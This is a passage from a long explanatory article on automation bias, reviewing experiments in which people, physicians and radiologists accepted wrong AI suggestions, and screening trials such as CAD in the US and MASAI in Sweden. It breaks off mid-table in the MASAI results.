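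Checking a suggestion takes the reviewer's time, but an error usually does the most harm to someone else, such as a patient or customer. Reviewers may therefore check less than that person would want, even if they sensibly weigh the consequences for themselves. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI that preselects job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output influenced the quality of their decisions.

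### Correct outputs teach trust

An AI that is right 98% of the time has a better than one in three chance of getting all of its first 50 suggestions right. A reviewer who has checked all 50 and found no errors will reasonably conclude that the AI is reliable, and may start to check less. This becomes dangerous at the first failure after people have repeatedly seen the automation work, which Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They distinguished wrong advice from missing advice, because a person may be ready for one but not the other.

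Experience can also make an AI look more reliable than it is. When reviewers miss an error, they remember the suggestion as correct. If the AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer notices 5, it will seem right 99.5% of the time instead of 98%. Checking less carefully therefore makes the AI look better, which seems to justify checking even less. Feedback on how cases turned out can break this cycle, but many jobs provide little of it.

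### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 1,372 participants answered seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

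Most participants could consult a chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, participants opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. Over all puzzles, including those where they left the chat closed, their accuracy depended heavily on what the chatbot would have told them:

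| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gave the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gave the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. Confidence did not clearly fall among participants given more of the faulty puzzles, so people seem to have learned little about the chatbot's reliability as they went along.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's effect. Its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who appeared to follow wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, is a better measure of the harm.

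Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone uses a tool such as a calculator for part of the work but continues to reason. Their analysis, however, counted it as surrender whenever someone opened the chat and followed a wrong answer. That would include someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, even though this person scrutinised the answer and reasoned badly.

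The second experiment tested whether people defer to the chatbot more when they are short of time, as we would expect if the time and effort of checking matter. Half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but among participants who opened the chat, about the same share followed wrong advice with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). This doesn't rule out that the time and effort of checking matter, because reading the chatbot's reply also takes time.

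### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, half of the participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. As before, the rates of following and rejecting advice below cover only puzzles for which participants opened the chat.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
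| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Puzzles solved, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants who received payment and feedback rejected more wrong advice and followed more correct advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

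The last row gives results for the one puzzle each person solved without the chatbot. Payment and feedback helped here too. Participants who had both solved 64% of puzzles unaided but only 46% when the chatbot was wrong. Although they did better in every condition than participants who had neither, bad advice lowered their accuracy more, by about 19 percentage points compared with 12.

Applying the break-even condition to these rates gives the highest AI accuracy at which such a review would still help. Without payment or feedback, participants were at most 1.6 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one (20.0% against 12.4%), so review would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 62% of the time. With payment and feedback, the ratio rose to 5.4 and the limit to about 84%. Both limits are overestimates, because some people who rejected a wrong answer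 then gave another wrong one.

Since participants received payment and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Payment gives people a reason to check, while feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes. An office could probably provide payment more easily than feedback.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Sometimes it is best to leave a question unanswered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always choose not to answer.

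The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these questions wrong. When an AI is usually right, following it is often sensible, and a drop in independent judgement may do no harm. Using a model that was usually wrong let them measure the effect of having an answer available separately from the benefit of the answer being right. The figures don't measure how accurate AI is in general, and newer models often answered most of the questions correctly.

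In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments that did not pay participants for accuracy, they were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The drop in accuracy understates the change, because it leaves out the questions that people would otherwise have declined. The third study allows a full account for participants who received no payment for accuracy:

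| Response | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28% | 11% |
| "I don't know" or similar | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% |

Wrong answers more than doubled. Most of the extra wrong answers were to questions that people would otherwise have declined to answer, but some were to questions they would have got right. In a clinic, answering instead of declining could mean that a doctor who would have asked a specialist no longer does.

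Other participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third study, these payments raised the share of questions that participants with AI declined from 2% to 8%, and raised accuracy from 11% to 16%. Participants also asked the AI for advice less often. In the last study, the advice appeared automatically. Without payment, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they had no AI.

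The participants may have been delegating sensibly, because they didn't know the advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that its inaccuracy rules this out. But when gains and losses are equal, it makes sense to answer whenever one thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong. Someone who had had good experiences with chatbots could reasonably have expected this one to be right more than half the time, and should then have answered every question. So the experiments show how much damage misplaced trust can do, but not that the trust was unreasonable. Whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct remains untested.

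### Doctors with planted errors

People working in medicine have training and more reason to be careful than people answering film trivia or solving puzzles. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

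Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 physicians, the recommendations were unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

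| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors averaged about 28 points. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since those who never read it could not have been misled by it.

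The physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after the course, which is consistent with what Parasuraman and Manzey had found about training. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A later trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested changes in how physicians receive the advice.

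The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't establish whether the errors made physicians do worse than they would have done without it, or by how much. Good advice presumably raised the first group's scores, so the 14-point gap includes both the help the second group missed and any harm from the errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the difference between right and wrong advice was about 40 points, but 25 of them came from the benefit of right advice.

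### Is the machine to blame, or the wrong information?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A doctor might do just as badly after reading a mistaken referral letter or hearing a colleague's wrong guess. If so, the trial shows that physicians are vulnerable to bad advice, but not that they are especially vulnerable to bad advice from a machine.

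The two readings predict different results in several tests:

| Test | If people defer to machines in particular | If any wrong information does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the same wrong advice to an AI or to a colleague | The AI's name causes a larger loss | The loss is the same |
| Record how much people check | They check the AI's advice less | They check both equally |
| Have the tool give no warning of a problem | People miss more problems than they would unaided | They miss no more than they would unaided |
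| Compare people by their trust in AI | Those with more trust lose more | Trust in AI makes little difference |

There is some evidence on the last two. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that imperfect aids lead to omission errors as well as commission errors. When a tool gives no warning, there is no wrong statement to mislead anyone, although one could argue that an alarm's silence amounts to a false all-clear. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong advice. But they may also be more trusting of advice from people, which the experiments did not measure.

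Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own answer towards an adviser's. Their own participants followed the AI much more readily. This suggests that people respond differently to human and machine advice, but the tasks also differed, and people have less reason to defend their own answer when they have no idea what the right one is, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

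The first test in the table would be the most informative, but Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Qazi and colleagues did not run it. For now, the objection is a good reason to be cautious about the label "automation bias", though the physicians still made wrong diagnoses. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. Teaching people how AI fails might help if they trust machines too much, but if any wrong suggestion disrupts a doctor's reasoning, it would be better to delay the suggestion until the doctor has reached a view.

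### When is it reasonable to accept?

Suppose a person is right in 70% of cases and an AI in 95%, and the person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The best policy is to accept them all. Over 1,000 cases, the person will then accept 50 wrong answers, and a researcher who looks only at those 50 will find an over-reliance rate of 100%. Yet the person gets 250 more cases right than they would have alone. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice in some settings.

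Accepting a suggestion is harder to defend when the person has information that the AI lacks, when a quick check would expose the error, or when a rare mistake could do great harm. The same is true when the person's job is to be an independent check. A second reader who always agrees with the AI may be making the best available guess in each case, but the organisation gains nothing from the second reading.

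Experiments in which the AI is often wrong make reliance look worse than it would be with a more accurate AI. Shaw and Nave's participants still gained from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Their scores with right and wrong advice average 51%, compared with 46% for people who had no chatbot. If the effects of right and wrong advice stayed the same size, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

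Researchers use such high error rates so that each participant sees enough errors in a short study. With seven puzzles and a chatbot that is wrong half the time, each participant sees three or four errors. If the chatbot were wrong 2% of the time, each would need about 175 puzzles to see as many. Planting errors at random also lets researchers separate the effect of wrong advice on accuracy from the effect of question difficulty.

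These experiments can't measure the total harm in everyday use, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If an error lowers physicians' scores by 28 points on the affected case, as the rough estimate from the trial in Pakistan suggests, an AI that was wrong in one case in 20 would lower their average score by 1.4 points compared with an AI that was always right. This assumes that people respond to rare errors as they do to common ones, but they may well be less alert when errors are rare, so each error could do more damage. On the other hand, a doctor at work can examine the patient and ask a colleague, which may make some errors easier to catch. In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw described the puzzle experiments as a clean demonstration, not a full map of how people use AI.

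Planted errors may also differ in kind from those an AI makes on its own. Shaw and Nave used the most tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, while Qazi and colleagues chose errors that a trained doctor should be able to spot. An AI in a hospital can make both kinds, and it can also make errors that no reviewer could detect from the patient's record because the relevant test was never done.

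## What happens to image reading when the AI is wrong?

Medical images suit experiments with wrong AI suggestions because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can usually establish the right answer. In a reader study, clinicians read a fixed set of images under controlled conditions, so researchers can also control how often the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports such a study with 27 radiologists at three levels of experience.

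The radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that runs roughly from "nothing there" to "almost certainly cancer". They believed that a new AI product had suggested the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the software. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the share of mammograms that each group put in the right category:

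| Average experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so this gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from correct ones, as in the trial of physicians in Pakistan. Some of the errors may also have been harmless, such as choosing "benign finding" when the right answer was "no finding", because neither category calls for further tests.

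In the main set of 40 mammograms, the AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. The formula for team accuracy gives about 62% for the least experienced radiologists, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the most experienced. Only the most experienced group did better than the suggestions alone, by about one percentage point.

### The Nottingham study

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used commercial AI software that made its own errors. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software from Lunit, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. An eye tracker recorded where they looked in both rounds.

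The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 26 | 6 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 14 |

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found 10 of the 14 unaided, but only 5 or 6 with the software. Automation bias would produce omission errors like these.

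Median specificity rose from 21% to 39% for the 14 women with false marks, although by the same logic commission errors should have increased. A typical reader cleared 3 of these women unaided and 5 or 6 with the false marks on screen. Hall (2026) concludes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the radiologists handled the false marks well and maintained good specificity. That is generous, since a typical reader would still have recalled 8 or 9 of the 14.

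AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example that suggests why false marks might have helped. The software put three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. A score as low as 35 may well reassure a reader who is already suspicious.

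Whether a result counts as a false positive also depends on the threshold researchers set. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used software from the same company but counted an examination as positive only if it scored 40 or more. An earlier study had chosen that threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. At that threshold, the AI's result for the woman in the example would count as a true negative.

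### Did the readers just recall fewer women?

All ten readers worked without AI first. In the second round, with AI, they found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. The same would have happened if they had become less willing to recall women for some unrelated reason. If half of them had started with the AI, this explanation could have been separated from the effect of the software. Memory is less of a worry, because a reader who recognised a case would probably have repeated the earlier answer, making the two rounds more alike.

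The proportion of women with cancer also matters. It was two-thirds in the test, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in MASAI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study shows how strongly this can affect readers. They took 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women with cancer, and had three radiologists double-read them without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers also had access to the decisions the hospital's own radiologists had made about the same mammograms years before.

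| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and began to recall women more readily. (The hospital radiologists also knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, so the first two rows differ in other ways too.) The AI, calibrated for ordinary screening, then seems to have partly reversed this shift. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

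Sensitivity and specificity both moved in the same direction as in Nottingham, but the order of the rounds was fixed here too. Better evidence on this point comes from an older study by Alberdi and colleagues, which gave an earlier generation of detection software to one group of readers but not to another. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports that the unaided group identified 46% of the cancers that the software missed, and the aided group only 21%. Since nobody read the images twice, the order of reading cannot explain the difference.

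Bernstein and colleagues ran an experiment with a sham AI that labelled chest X-rays "Normal" or "Abnormal". Their analysis covered five radiologists, who read 90 X-rays once without AI and three times with it, under varying conditions. For four cancer patients whose X-rays the sham AI labelled normal, misses rose from 2.7% without AI to between 20.7% and 33.0% with it. For eight healthy patients whose X-rays it labelled abnormal, false alarms rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

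The radiologists again read without AI first, but a general change in how readily they raised an alarm could not have increased both false alarms and missed findings. General tiredness is also unlikely to explain the errors, because the radiologists became more accurate on X-rays with correct labels. The wrong labels seem to have swayed them towards false alarms on normal X-rays and towards missed findings on abnormal ones.

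False alarms rose in this experiment but fell in Nottingham, possibly because the AI's output was presented differently. An experimenter read the words "Normal" or "Abnormal" aloud to Bernstein's radiologists, while the Nottingham readers saw scores, some of them low. Bernstein's percentages are also very rough because they are based on four missed cancers and eight false alarms.

The experiments make it likely that readers overlook some cancers because the AI missed them. The size of the effect is much less certain. Taib and colleagues' study was a pilot with one company's software, and its readers had little practice with AI. With more experience, readers might learn the AI's weaknesses or come to trust it more.

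### Where the readers looked

The eye tracker counted fixations, short pauses of the gaze on one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, the Nottingham readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the cases with false marks, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false marks. Hall quotes the researchers as finding no change in fixations when the AI was right.

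Taib and colleagues infer that readers searched less hard and therefore overlooked cancers. But over a 25-second reading, the change is less than one fixation, which seems too little to explain why a typical reader missed four or five of the ten cancers found without AI. An average over the whole image could hide a larger change around the tumour. Readers may also have looked straight at the cancer and judged it harmless, partly because the software had not marked it.

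Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found a clearer change in gaze and better results when radiologists used AI. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
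| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the area of the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader 1. The improvement from 0.93 to 0.97 was statistically significant, but the changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time were not.

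The radiologists spent more time on the lesions and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right places, but a cancer outside those places gets less attention. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers calls the risk of wrong AI information relatively low, because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. But the harm also depends on how people respond when the AI is wrong.

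AI can widen a radiologist's search rather than narrow it. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who saw boxes around suspicious areas found lesions sooner, but also spent longer on each image and looked at more of the lungs.

### How an average gain can hide a loss

The Nottingham and Gommers studies can both be right, because Taib and colleagues in Nottingham analysed separately the cancers that the AI missed, whereas Gommers and colleagues averaged over all the cancers in their set.

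Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers find 32 percentage points fewer of those missed cancers with the AI than without it. This lowers their overall sensitivity by 0.10 × 32 = 3.2 points. To make up for it, they must find at least 3.2 ÷ 0.90 = 3.6 points more of the cancers that the AI marks.

In an illustrative group of 1,000 women with cancer, the AI marks 900 of the cancers and misses 100. Without AI, a reader finds 71 of the 100 that the AI misses and, say, 765 of the other 900 (85%), or 836 in all. With AI, the reader finds 39 of the 100 and 810 of the 900 (90%), or 849 in all. Average sensitivity rises by 1.3 points. The reader finds cancers in 45 more of the women whose cancers the AI marks, but misses cancers in 32 other women that they would have found without the AI.

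The required gain rises quickly if the AI misses more:

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Loss of overall sensitivity | Gain needed on the other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 6.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 35% | 11.2 points | 17.2 points |

The last row matches the Nottingham test set, in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. We can't use that set to judge whether the software does more good than harm, because the researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes.

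Average sensitivity can rise even when readers do much worse on the cancers that the AI misses. In Gommers and colleagues' study, sensitivity rose by 5.5 points. The average would have risen by the same amount if their AI had missed 10% of the cancers and the readers' sensitivity had fallen by 32 points on those but risen by 9.7 points on the rest.

Sometimes there is little room for such a gain. The cancers that the AI marks are often the more visible ones, because people and AI tend to struggle with the same cases. A reader who already finds 97% of these cancers can gain at most 3 percentage points on them, which would not make up for the loss in the example. We need the large screening trials to tell whether the gains outweigh the losses at realistic error rates.

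### Why a missing mark may be riskier than a false one

When the software marks a spot by mistake, the radiologist can examine it, compare it with the other breast or an older image, and dismiss it. But if the software misses an abnormality, the radiologist has no particular spot to check and can catch the mistake only by searching the whole image as carefully as they would without the software.

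Such a search will almost never find anything. Take the MASAI figure of 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women, and suppose that the software marks 90% of the cancers and wrongly marks 10% of the healthy women:

| Per 1,000 women | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 6.1 | 99.3 | about 1 in 17 |
| Unmarked | 0.7 | 893.9 | about 1 in 1,300 |

A radiologist would get plenty of practice at rejecting the AI's false marks, but could read a thousand unmarked mammograms without coming across a cancer it had missed. They would also soon learn about false alarms from further tests, but would learn about missed cancers late, if at all.

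People may also assume that the software rarely misses anything. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists about software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Many trusted that the makers had tuned it to catch as many aneurysms as possible, and showed little concern about what it might miss.

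In the Swedish study, the radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative between the two sessions and only 6 from negative to positive. In 57 of the 168, the woman had cancer. The radiologists were more likely to wrongly change a reading to negative when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, and most of the net loss in detected cancers was among smaller tumours.

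Radiologists can be sceptical of AI marks, perhaps sometimes too sceptical. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist.

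False marks can still do harm, as Bernstein and colleagues found with chest X-rays. A mark in the wrong place can also contribute to a missed cancer. *The message matters*, which examines how people search for cancers when few images contain one, cites experiments in which readers missed more cancers when the software marked nothing or the wrong area.

Taib and colleagues want software makers to prioritise avoiding missed cancers, but without adding marks. Readers in their study took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. It is hard to do both with an existing model, because lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also marks more healthy tissue. Doing both requires a more accurate model.

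### Which radiologists are most affected?

Several small studies support the finding by Dratsch and colleagues that inexperienced readers are easier to mislead. Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false mark. In each session they read some scans with AI and some without, which avoids the problem of a fixed order. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the software had put a false mark there. For the three most experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 in both conditions.

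Experience offered less protection in a Milan study by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI's BI-RADS suggestions by one category, a change small enough to be plausible. When radiologists saw the suggestion first, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, though each group had only two people. Across all six radiologists, reading the mammogram before seeing the suggestion made little difference, with rates of 33.9% and 36.1%.

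*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) covers a much larger group of 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays with and without AI. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from about 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. For estimates of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

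Radiologists' years of experience did not predict who would benefit from AI help, nor did specialising in chest imaging or familiarity with AI tools. The AI's mistakes mattered more. Radiologists benefited less from its help, or did worse with it, when its predictions were further from the truth.

This may not contradict the smaller studies, because Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all the AI's advice, good and bad. Inexperienced readers may lose more from bad advice but also gain more from good advice. In Kim and colleagues' study, the AI raised the inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the fall could have been due to chance. The experienced readers had little to gain or lose.

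Yu and colleagues also found a statistical problem with the common claim that AI helps weaker readers most. Someone who happens to do badly on a set of images will usually do better on them the next time, with or without AI, so poor readers seem to benefit even if the AI has no effect. The researchers found a strong link between low unaided skill and large gains when they measured both on the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each.

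Individual habits can also matter, and an average for the whole group would hide the differences between readers. In the Swedish study, one radiologist was the second reader for every mammogram, while two others shared the first reading. In the session with AI, the second reader reversed 41% of their positive calls, and the first readers reversed 21% of theirs.

### Faster reading without better accuracy

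Most of these experiments included far more disease, or far more AI errors, than a radiologist would normally see. Lemke and colleagues (2026), at the Technical University of Munich, instead used chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the images once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI tools.

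None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. When checking for lung nodules or fluid around the lungs, some radiologists were less accurate with certain tools than without them, because they raised more false alarms. Three of the five radiologists worked faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. Four of the five felt more confident with it, as did the people who solved puzzles with a chatbot.

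The study checked the tools' findings against the radiologists' original reports, supplemented by CT scans where available. If a tool found a real nodule that the original report had left out and no CT scan had shown, the study would have counted it as a false alarm, which could make the tools look somewhat worse than they were.

The time saved is useful in a busy department if accuracy holds up. Whether the extra confidence helps is harder to judge. With some of the tools, some radiologists asked a senior colleague for help less often, which saves time when they are right but removes a check when the AI has misled them.

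## Does AI support preserve accuracy in real screening programmes?

Reader studies can show that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists, but only results from working screening programmes can show whether the benefit of good suggestions outweighs that harm. Results from American programmes long before today's AI were disappointing.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was earlier software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram and left the radiologist to judge each mark. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) trace how it spread in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. The Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists still used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its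 payments for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The early studies that supported CAD tested how many cancers the software could mark on selected images, which does not reliably show what radiologists do with the marks.

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. It covered 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). With CAD, 32% more women were recalled and 20% more had a biopsy, but radiologists did not clearly find more cancers. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. That is 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every cancer the software marked.

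Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD and 129,807 that they had read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was between 91% and 92% in both. Among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between CAD users and non-users. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup, but the lower sensitivity with CAD fits the evidence that readers overlook cancers the software doesn't mark.

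CAD did better in an English trial of 31,057 women, described in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Most of the women's mammograms were read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist with CAD. The two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and the one with CAD found 198 but recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). This is hard to reconcile with the American findings, because if the software were useless, one reader using it should find fewer cancers than two readers. Radiologists in the trial may have examined the marks more conscientiously than radiologists in routine practice. The trial also had a different aim, to test whether software could replace a second reader, which is closer to how European programmes now want to use AI.

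### How MASAI worked

MASAI, the Swedish trial, also replaced human readings with software. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, set out the procedure:

1. After each woman's mammogram, a computer assigned her at random to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI.
2. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored the examination from 1 to 10. Its calibration was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10.
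3. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
4. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas and rated each from 1 to 98. It hid these marks at first, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their reading.
5. The radiologist then cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

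The software could not recall anyone itself. Radiologists had instructions to recall the roughly 1% of women it rated as highest risk, unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of this group. Recalling the whole group would have caused many more false alarms.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score from the start. They wanted a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. Other researchers try to prevent this kind of influence. The bias should help as long as the score is informative, but if a cancer scores 3, only one radiologist reads the scan, and the low score gives that radiologist a reason to expect no cancer.

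### What MASAI found

The trial randomised 105,934 women, 19 of whom were not included in the analysis. The workload and detection figures in the table below come from Hernström and colleagues. The last three rows come from the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
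| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
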